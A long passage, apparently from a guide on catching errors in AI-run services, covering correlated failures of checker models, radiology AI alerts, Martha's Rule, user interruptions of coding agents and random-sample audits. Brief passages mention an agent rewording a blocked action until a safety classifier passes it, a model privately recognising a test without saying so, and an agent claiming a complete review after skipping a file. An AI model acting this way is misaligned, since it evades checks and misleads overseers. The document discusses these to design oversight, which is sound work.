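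These figures measure how often the classifier interrupts people, and Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions it lets through. Returning a block to the agent is also risky, because the agent may keep rewording the action until a version passes. A designer could reduce this risk by sending repeated blocks to a person.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

The confidence trigger in the running example flags 1,000 of the service's 10,000 cases and misses 216 of the service's 300 errors. Suppose the service adds a second check that catches 60% of all errors. If it also catches 60% of the 216 errors the trigger missed, about 86 remain undetected.

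But those 216 are the errors the first model made confidently, and whatever caused them may also make the second check miss them. If the second check catches only 45% of them, it misses about 119. It could still catch 60% of all errors, as this table shows.

| Errors by the first model's confidence | Second check flags | Second check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (already flagged) | 83 | 1 | 84 |
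| High (not flagged) | 97 | 119 | 216 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Here the second check finds nearly all the errors that were already going to a reviewer, but only 45% of the others. A supplier could truthfully advertise the overall rate of 60%, but the service would benefit only from the errors caught that no reviewer was going to see.

If the two checks failed independently, the share of errors that both miss would be the product of their miss rates, 72% × 40% = 28.8%. In the table it is 39.6%. The difference of 10.8 percentage points, about 32 errors a month, is the covariance of their misses, which measures their tendency to miss the same errors.

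Ghanem gives the equivalent formula for a model that writes software and a checker that looks for flaws in it. Flaws escape at a rate equal to the writer's flaw rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate, plus the covariance between the two across cases. This covariance tends to be positive even when the writer and checker have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for both. Răduță and colleagues calculate the escape rate of their layered system by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

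The second check must also fit within the reviewers' capacity. Of the 9,000 cases the confidence trigger leaves unflagged, 8,784 are right. If the second check wrongly flags 3% of those, reviewers receive about 264 false alarms along with the 97 errors, which fits within their 500 remaining places. A 5% rate would exceed that limit. If the service also keeps the rule for payments to new accounts, only about 140 places remain for errors and false alarms, so the false-alarm rate could be at most about 0.5%.

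The service might do better to take review places from the confidence trigger. About one in 12 of the cases that trigger flags is an error, compared with more than one in four for a second check with 3% false alarms. According to the table, the second check would also catch nearly all the errors that the confidence trigger would no longer catch.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, the service needs labelled cases that include the first model's real errors. It runs the existing triggers and the new check on these cases, then counts the errors that the new check flags and the existing triggers miss. It should also count the correct outputs that the new check flags.

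A test with 100 wrong outputs would contain about 72 high-confidence errors. A measured catch rate of 45% on those 72 could be off by 11 or 12 percentage points either way, so the test could barely distinguish 45% from 60%.

Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio for comparing checkers. It divides a checker's miss rate on the first model's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently of that model. If the checker misses 55% of the model's errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is about 1.4. A ratio of 1 means the checker and the model fail independently, and a higher ratio means they share failures. The planted errors need to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

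Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of fault, because a checker may be independent of a model on one type but not another. For example, a second model might reliably catch wrong amounts but misread the returns policy in the same way as the first. The service should also repeat the measurement whenever it changes either model.

### How often models err together

In an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986, 27 programmers each wrote their own version of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

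In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. They ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear clause in a refund policy could mislead several models in the same way, so rewriting the clause may help more than adding another checker.

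Still, when Ron and colleagues let groups of three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures. A disagreement trigger can catch errors that a vote misses. If two of the three programs make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one, but its different answer would still send the case to a person.

The gain was smaller in another experiment. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. They multiplied two programs' failure counts and divided by the number of tests to calculate how many failures the programs would share by chance. For instance, two programs that fail 20 and 30 of 100 tests would share six. The models' programs shared far more failures than expected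 by chance.

Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. With programs from a single model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Some of the overlap in failures may reflect hard tests, so Nogueira and colleagues analysed unusual inputs separately from ordinary ones. But when they read the code, they found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

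A disagreement trigger can catch a question that both models get wrong, as long as they give different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

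A choice between approving and refusing has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The service can make disagreement more informative by also comparing details, such as the amount and the policy clause each model relied on. If two models approve the same refund under different clauses, the refund may be worth reviewing.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. But the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. When both were wrong, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same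 wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though neither company had publicly stated any link between them.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research. A surprising event will also make almost any sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

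Shared errors also affect models that grade other models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. In Kim and colleagues' tests, graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company. They also underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

The bias doesn't always favour a grader's own family. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, GPT's predictions of success were 23 points higher for its own model's software fixes than for another family's, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's fixes than for its own. GPT's fixes succeeded more often, which may explain part of both gaps. Agreement among the models was also a poor guide to accuracy. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions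 were right. Prompting the models to look for bugs produced more disagreement.

### Disagreement between radiologists and AI

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on disagreement triggers in real use. There, the AI system checks a radiologist's reading of the image, rather than the reverse, but a disagreement still leads a person to look again.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images separately. If a radiologist using the AI software judged the images normal but the software classified them as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

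Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert. It showed the alert in 2,233 of them, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077. Doctors called 541 of these women back for further tests and diagnosed 204 cancers, about one for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal, so it wasn't a reliable replacement for them.

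After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalls were no more frequent with AI. But radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study was not randomised. Some used it mostly for images it had already labelled normal, and the result depends on how well the adjustment removed that bias. More than half of the additional cancers were an early form called DCIS, which may never become dangerous. The study also did not establish whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

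*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a smaller study in Scotland that used a much more sensitive trigger. The researchers had AI read the images of 10,889 women but hid its results until the usual two readers had finished. The AI recommended recalling 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Radiologists looked at those images again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening found.

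That is one cancer for every 122 extra reviews, compared with one for every 11 alerts in Germany. Of the extra reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less, and the total workload rose by 6%. A stricter threshold would have limited the increase to 4% but missed one of the 11 cancers. If the refund service's second check flagged cases at the Scottish rate, it would send about 1,240 a month to its reviewers. At the rate German radiologists saw alerts, it would send about 90.

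The Scottish readers gave their own opinion before seeing any result from the AI. The German radiologists gave theirs before seeing an alert, but their worklist already showed which examinations the software had labelled normal. The refund service can follow the Scottish design by having its second model answer before seeing the first model's output.

### Learning when to hand over a case

A service can also train a small model to decide whether the AI system or a person should handle each case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, one such system developed largely at Google. CoDoC learns from the diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to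 be right. It then accepts the AI's result where the AI does better and passes the other cases to clinicians.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past British mammograms from 25,856 women. Compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, it would have reduced false positives by 25% and radiologists' work by 66% while finding as many cancers. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it also passed more cases involving women over 70 to radiologists. The AI did worse than the radiologists for these women. The tests were simulations on old records, so they couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the cases CoDoC passed to them.

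CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from people tested for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, but not the other two. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained CoDoC on the answers to the test set to find the best result any method based on confidence could achieve, and those two systems still barely improved. Handing cases to people is useful only if they do better than the AI on an identifiable group of cases.

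CoDoC also uses only the AI's confidence score to assess a new case, so it has the same limits as any corrected score. A refund service could give its deferral model other facts, such as the result of the ledger check. The service would also need staff decisions on a broad sample of past cases, including easy ones, to compare staff with the AI.

A later paper, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, describes a similar system for judging liver scarring from scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing the most advanced scarring, the AI was better at early disease, and combining them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past British mammograms. But when it ran in the background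 at 12 sites, the new images were different enough that its thresholds needed recalibrating. A deferral model trained on old scores would need checking for the same problem before use.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Another possible check is to examine the numbers a model computes internally instead of the words it produces. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers want such tools because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss more.

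*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool uses two copies of a model, trained together. One describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

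The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now supply information to Anthropic's monitors for deployed models, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

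Internal monitors seem best suited to catching errors where the model has relevant information but leaves it out of its report. An agent that skips a file but claims a complete review might show some internal trace of the omission. A model that has misread the refund policy may show nothing unusual because, as Yax and colleagues argue, a false belief can look the same internally as a true one.

Most organisations also can't inspect the internal activity of a model they use through a supplier's service. They depend on the supplier to run the monitor, and would need the supplier to test it on their own labelled errors before counting it as a trigger.

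## Review started by users, patients and staff

Customers can tell when a refund hasn't arrived, even if they can't see a model's internal activity. A service can let customers, patients and staff send such cases to a reviewer themselves, in four main ways.

| Route | Who uses it | What they may know | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a human | Customer or patient, during the exchange | What they meant, and that the system has misunderstood | Whether the answer follows the rules |
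| Query | The next worker in the chain | What the returned goods or the patient look like | What the customer or patient told the system |
| Complaint | Customer or patient, afterwards | That the money or treatment never came | The cause, and whether it affected others |
| Appeal | The person the decision concerns | Facts that the decision left out | The evidence and reasoning, unless the service discloses them |

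The next worker in the chain sees many cases and can spot patterns. A warehouse clerk who handles 50 returns a day may notice that the system keeps approving refunds for the wrong item. But the clerk may also assume that somebody has already checked the approvals.

Complaints and appeals mostly reveal errors that hurt the person who makes them. A customer who receives $40 too much has little reason to report it, so a service that relied on complaints would learn about wrongful refusals but almost nothing about wrongful payments.

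These triggers also depend on the model more than they seem, because much of what a customer knows about the case comes from the model. If the model misreads the returns policy and tells a customer that the deadline has passed, the customer may believe it. The service can reduce this risk by copying the relevant clause directly from the policy document into its reply.

### Martha's Rule

Patients and families in English hospitals can trigger a review under Martha's Rule. The scheme followed the death in 2021 of Martha Mills, aged 13, who developed sepsis in a hospital where staff did not respond to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had gone to intensive care earlier. Under the scheme, as described in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), staff must ask patients at least daily how they feel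 and whether they are getting better or worse. If patients or families think the ward isn't responding to a decline, they can call a helpline for an urgent review by a different team. Staff can also call the helpline.

The scheme began at 143 pilot sites in May 2024 and covered 221 by March 2026. According to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), it will reach every accident and emergency department by March 2028. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives these totals for September 2024 to March 2026:

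| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to intensive care, a specialist or some other higher level of care. Another 1,930 led to other changes in treatment, such as new medicines or tests. The remaining 1,832 led to no further change.

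Staff calls were about twice as likely as family calls to concern a deteriorating patient. But a hospital that accepted only staff calls to improve precision would have missed nearly three-quarters of the calls about deterioration. Many of the other calls were also useful, with 3,340 raising clinical concerns such as delayed tests or medication problems.

The calls also picked up patients whom the hospitals' rules had missed. From June 2025, hospitals reported whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review anyway. In 1,816 of the 2,255 deterioration calls with an earlier score (81%), the score would not have triggered one. Of those calls, 1,248 led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

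Families have less reason to call when a high score has already brought a team to the bedside, so the calls overrepresent patients with low scores and don't show that the scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients. Nobody knows how many patients deteriorated without a call, so the figures don't give a capture rate either.

The figures also do not show how many patients the scheme saved, because there is no comparison group. Ward staff might have noticed the same decline an hour later, or the patient might have recovered without the change in treatment. Monthly calls rose from 248 to 1,180, partly because more hospitals were taking part.

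The *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, a study by NIHR, England's public funder of health research, plans to analyse trends over time at all sites. Hospitals that joined later could serve as a comparison for those that joined earlier. However, the first hospitals volunteered, so they may already have differed from the others.

### Users who supervise an agent

Someone working with an AI agent can start a review at any moment by interrupting it. Anthropic's February 2026 study of the coding agent Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, adds that experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's work steps compared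 with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one at a time, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the change may come from users adjusting their settings, because Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. The figures also can't show whether experienced users step in at the right times. These users still let more than 90% of steps run without interruption, and they may have missed errors in some of them.

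Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. People may also supervise less closely where mistakes are harder to spot. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 87% of the agents' actions on simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

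On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This rate alone doesn't show that the agent is the better judge of when a person should step in. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and makes a mistake in 30 of them. It pauses at 150 steps, and people interrupt it at 70. If the pauses are random, they will coincide with about four or five of the mistakes. If the agent is good at recognising trouble, they might coincide with 25. In both cases, the agent pauses more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

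An agent could pause more often by asking about trivial choices, and many of Claude Code's questions are about the user's preferences. To find out whether an agent pauses in the right places, a designer has to count the mistakes in the steps where it didn't pause.

### Designing the route

Hospitals have tried two ways of passing on patients' concerns. *Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026) reviews 35 studies covering 22 schemes in several countries. In some schemes, patients and families contact an outside team directly. In others, they tell the ward staff, who are supposed to escalate the concern. Patients tend to find telling the ward staff less confrontational, but it relies on the same people whose failure to escalate may be the problem.

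If a customer types "I want to speak to a person" and the model decides whether to pass the request on, the trigger depends on the model's judgement. An AI service can avoid this by providing a button that ordinary software handles. It can also search messages for words such as "human" and "complaint", so that people who don't see the button still reach someone.

The button should be visible at every step, including in the message that announces a decision. *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule* notes that hospital patients who are getting worse struggle to remember the procedure, which limits their calls. Customers are similarly unlikely to remember a paragraph in the terms they accepted when they opened an account. The next worker to handle the output also needs a button, ideally on the screen where they act on it.

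People should not have to prove an error to get a review. Martha's Rule requires only a concern, and Déom and colleagues found that patients often lacked the words or the knowledge to explain what was wrong. A customer who has never seen a record can't show that the model misread it. Requiring no proof leads to more requests about outputs that were right, though hospital staff who feared many calls generally found that few came. In March 2026, English hospitals received between five and six Martha's Rule calls per site.

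The reviewer should be someone who did not make the first decision. The core standards in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* require a clinician who has the skills to assess deterioration and is not directly responsible for the patient's ongoing care. Similarly, in a refund service, an appeal should not go back to the same model or to the employee who approved its decision. The reviewer also needs the power to change the outcome, and should read the customer's account before the model's explanation, which might otherwise persuade them.

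The service should set a time limit based on the harm waiting could do. The hospital standards call for prompt reviews but set no limit in minutes, and Déom and colleagues found that later studies often reported slow or uncertain responses. A refund might wait two working days, but a question about a prescription might need an answer before the patient takes the next dose. If the limit passes, the software should alert a more senior person and, where safe, hold the action.

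The service should record every request it refuses, with the reason and the name of whoever refused it. Without this record, a manager can't tell whether a month with few reviews had few requests or many refusals. In some of the hospital studies, staff treated concerns as complaints or described families as demanding. HEFMA's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) reports that a review of 2,500 families' experiences of maternity care in Nottingham found that staff had ignored women, dismissed complaints and silenced parents and junior colleagues. Someone independent should check a sample of the refusals, and the person who made the request should always hear the outcome.

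### Who asks for a review

All these routes depend on someone deciding to speak up. People who don't know that software made a decision have no reason to ask for a person to check it. Others trust the system, like the airline customer who left satisfied with a refund that didn't exist. Déom and colleagues similarly found that some hospital patients saw no need to call because they trusted staff to notice any decline.

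Fear stops others from speaking up. In 16 of the 31 studies that covered the views of patients and families, people said they felt anxious, powerless or frustrated about doing so. They worried about seeming rude, burdening busy staff or damaging their relationship with the people providing care. A customer asking for a refund has less to lose, but an employee may hesitate to question a tool that their manager chose.

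Many people also don't know that the route exists. NHS England describes a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people in which 32% had heard of Martha's Rule. People with higher education were four times more likely to know of it. In Healthwatch Swindon's local survey, *Martha's Rule*, 43% of 115 respondents had heard of the rule, but many confused it with other services, such as the hospital's advice and complaints service.

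Staff can widen these gaps by choosing whom to tell about the scheme. Three studies in Déom and colleagues' review described staff doing this, based partly on how stressed a family seemed or whether they might misuse the scheme. Ten studies reported that language barriers limited families' access to information. There is little research on this, partly because three of the 35 studies excluded people who didn't speak English.

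The English call figures are less clear about who is left out. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of calls about deterioration but only 21.3% of periods of hospital care. For the least deprived fifth, the figures were 14.5% and 18.2%. This seems at odds with the survey, in which people with higher incomes were more aware. But patients from poorer areas may deteriorate more often, and the figures include calls that staff made for them. The pilot hospitals may also have served poorer areas than average. So poorer families could still be less likely to call when they need to.

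Children under 16 accounted for 6.7% of the calls but 9.2% of the periods of care. None of the 323 calls about deterioration in patients aged 18 or under came from the patient.

People need less confidence to raise a concern when everyone is asked the same question. The daily question in Martha's Rule prompted 448 of the calls about deterioration, 80% of which led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Patients' answers can also give early warning. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* describes a test with 103 patients, in which the wellness ratings of those who felt worse were associated with their early warning scores two to six hours later. A refund service could message every customer after a week to ask, in the language they used to make the request, whether the right amount arrived.

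Some people won't reply, so the service still can't treat silence as evidence that an output was right. Suppose 120 errors a month leave customers with too little money, and half of those customers are fluent in the service's language. If half of the fluent customers ask for a review but only a tenth of the others do, the service will hear about 30 errors in the first group and six in the second. In its records, the system will appear to fail fluent customers five times as often, although each group had 60 errors. If the service uses those records to decide where to add rules, it will direct more review to fluent customers, who were already getting most of it.

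## Random review to find what the triggers miss

In the previous example, errors looked five times as common among fluent customers because those customers complained more. In random review, staff read cases picked by chance. A customer's language does not affect which cases are picked, so staff would find errors in both groups at the rate they occur. Short of reading every case, random review is the only way to learn how many errors the triggers miss in a live service.

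### Why flagged cases make a trigger look good

Suppose the refund service has only its confidence trigger, which flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases and catches 84 of 300 errors, a capture rate of 28%. If staff check only the flagged cases, they know of only those 84 errors, so the capture rate appears to be 100%, as it would for any trigger. If customers report another 20 errors, the rate appears to be 81%.

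Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 people scanned for cancer, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of those and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the people biopsied, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

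But doctors checked three-quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones. Weighting each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked corrects for this. The 50 cancers found among the abnormal scans become 50 × 100/75, or about 67, and the five found among the normal scans become 5 × 400/40, or 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction assumes that the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If they had biopsies because they had symptoms, they were more likely to have cancer, and 57% is too low. Complaints to the refund service are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how likely a given error is to produce one. A customer who received too much money is almost certain not to complain, and weighting can't correct for errors that are never reported. If the service instead draws a sample by computer,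 it knows every case's chance of selection because it set that chance.

### Estimating the missed errors

The confidence trigger leaves 9,000 cases unflagged. Suppose the service draws 400 of them at random and reviewers find that 10 are wrong. Each sampled case represents 22.5 unflagged cases, so the trigger missed an estimated 225 errors. It caught 84, which brings the estimated total to 309 and the estimated capture rate to about 27%, close to the true 28%.

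With only ten errors found, the estimate is imprecise. The exact binomial 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.2% to just under 4.6%, which means roughly 110 to 410 missed errors and a capture rate between 17% and 43%. The service can still rule out the 81% estimated from complaints. These figures assume that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they overlook some, the true number of missed errors is higher.

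The precision of the estimated error rate depends mainly on how many cases reviewers read, and very little on their share of the total. A sample of 400 from 90,000 cases would give almost the same margin of error as 400 from 9,000. US rules on cervical smears set a share instead. Most laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cases their staff judge negative, according to guidance from CMS (2025), the agency that regulates them. A small laboratory with 200 negative cases a month would recheck 20, which might catch an occasional mistake but would be too few to give a useful error rate. For the refund service, 10% would be 900 cases, but its reviewers can read only 500 more after the flagged ones.

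A sample of 400 is also too small to show most changes from one month to the next. If the rate of missed errors doubled from 2.5% to 5%, the next sample would contain about 20 errors instead of 10, and chance could plausibly explain that difference. The service can estimate the rate more precisely by combining several months of samples, as long as the model, the trigger and the mix of cases have stayed the same.

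### When the sample contains no errors

If reviewers found no errors in the 400 cases, the same calculation would give no missed errors and a capture rate of 100%. Cronin and Vickers show that a single missed case can sharply lower such a result. In their example, the corrected figure would fall from 100% to 87% if one cancer were found among the 40 people with normal scans. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported catching 100% of cases after correction. One missed case among the patients checked would have cut that to 70%.

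When a random sample contains no errors, an upper limit on the error rate among unflagged cases is more useful than an estimate of zero. The earlier 3/*n* rule approximates this limit. If a share *p* of the unflagged cases are wrong, the chance that *n* cases drawn at random include no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 400 cases, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. If the service finds no errors in 400 cases, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.75%, which still allows up to 67 missed errors among 9,000 cases. If the trigger had caught 84 errors, its capture rate could be as low as 56%.

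The service can calculate the sample size *n* it needs from the error rate *p* it wants to rule out. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors found | Months needed at 400 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 75 |

Each tenfold reduction in the target requires about ten times as many cases. Meeting the target in the last row would take more than six years, and the service would probably replace its model long before then.

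A service can meet its target and still fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of including at least one error, which would prevent the service from showing that the rate is below 1%. A sample of 473 would allow for one error, and a sample of 628 would allow for two. The service has to choose the sample size in advance, because if it keeps drawing new samples until one contains no errors, it will eventually pass the test whatever the true rate is.

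The refund service also has to settle the trigger before anyone sees the results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives similar limits for software that selects relevant items from a large collection, and makes this a condition of its guarantees. Suppose the service finds 10 errors in its sample and then adjusts the trigger until it would have flagged six of them. Only four would count as missed, but the designer fitted the new trigger to these errors. It will probably do worse on others, and the service needs a new sample to check.

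### Sampling high-stakes cases more heavily

A simple random sample can easily miss errors that are rare but serious. Suppose 600 of a month's 9,000 unflagged cases are account closures, six of those are wrong, and each wrongful closure costs $2,000. A random sample of 400 cases would include about 27 closures, and about three times in four it would miss all six wrong ones. Finding no errors in 27 closures is still consistent with an error rate of about 10%, or roughly 60 wrongful closures a month.

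The service can instead sample closures separately and more heavily, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Here it draws 200 closures and 200 other cases.

| | Closures | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged cases | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| Cases sampled | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Weight of each sampled case | 3 | 42 | |
| Errors found | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Estimated missed errors | 6 | 210 | 216 |

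This sample has a 91% chance of including at least one of the six wrongful closures. Without the weights, seven errors in 400 cases would give an estimate of about 158 missed errors instead of 216, because half the sample comes from a group with a low error rate.

Oversampling a group with a high error rate inflates the estimated overall error rate unless the results are weighted. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) reports an audit of 610 AI outputs that included extra cases from the weakest models. Weighting lowered one estimate of the error rate among accepted outputs by 4.57 percentage points.

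Six wrongful closures cost $12,000, as much as 300 wrong refunds at $40 each. If a review costs $10 and reviewers correct 80% of errors, as assumed earlier, reviewing every closure is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 0.6%. The estimated rate is 1%, which favours reviewing every closure, but that estimate is based on only two errors, too few to be confident that the true rate is above 0.6%.

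The extra closures in the sample make the estimate for all other cases less precise. With only 200 other cases sampled, the 95% interval for missed errors outside closures runs from about 70 to 480. The best split depends on what the service wants to estimate. Neyman allocation, a standard method, samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it, which for an error rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the service wants the most precise estimate of the number of missed errors, this method makes only 17 of the 400 sampled cases closures. If it wants to estimate their total cost, and errors outside closures cost $40 each, the number rises to about 278. An even split is a reasonable compromise.

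A first sample can also show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of 350 LinkedIn records that the language model Qwen had labelled. The auditors found 62 records that the model should have flagged and eight that it had flagged wrongly. They estimated that the misses caused 91% of the bias in their analysis, so their method directed further review to unflagged records. With an added rule based on location, they found 28 misses and 12 false positives, and the method directed the next round to both flagged and unflagged records.

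### Adjusting the trigger from spot checks

Random review can also adjust a confidence threshold directly. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a person reviews every case below the threshold and spot-checks the others at random. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, sending more cases to review, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

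Suppose a service wants to miss at most 30% of its errors and spot-checks 5% of the cases above the threshold. Each error found in a spot check represents 20 errors, because the case had a one in 20 chance of being selected. Finding one therefore raises the threshold about 43 times as far as finding an error among the flagged cases lowers it. The threshold settles when the increases and decreases balance, which happens when the share of errors missed is close to 30%.

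Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works however poor the confidence score is, but a poorer score means reviewing more cases. With a useless score, missing no more than 30% of errors requires reviewing about 70% of all cases, and the refund service has reviewers for only 15%. A service with a fixed number of reviewers may have to accept whatever capture rate they can achieve and measure that rate with its random sample.

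The guarantee is also weak when there have been few errors. The gap between the actual share of missed errors and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/*n*, where η is the step size for adjusting the threshold, γ is the spot-check rate and *n* is the expected number of errors so far. With a step size of 0.01 and a 5% spot-check rate, the gap could be as large as 40 percentage points after the refund service's first month, when *n* is 300. After a year, when *n* is 3,600, it would be at most 3.3 points.

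In tests on 7,040 responses to unsafe requests, scored by GPT-5.4, all three versions of the method came close to their targets. On a smaller set that included attempts to fool automated judges, the two more efficient versions missed slightly more errors than intended. The theory assumes that the human reviewer is always right.

### What hospitals found by sampling charts

Hospitals have long relied on staff to report harm to patients, and random samples of patient records show how much harm those reports miss. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 randomly chosen records from three American hospitals.

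One method was the Global Trigger Tool, a structured way to review a patient's chart. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for clues such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether care harmed the patient, and a doctor confirms the result. The reviewers read randomly selected charts and used the clues only to decide where to look within each one.

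The three methods together found 393 adverse events, meaning physical injuries that medical care caused or contributed to. The Global Trigger Tool found 354 of them (90.1%), an automated search of the diagnosis codes recorded at discharge found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four. The voluntary reports missed all 22 events that required life-saving treatment or contributed to a death.

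At one hospital, a separate team led by doctors also examined everything on record about the same patients. Compared with that review, the Global Trigger Tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, the discharge codes identified 5.8%, and the voluntary reports identified none.

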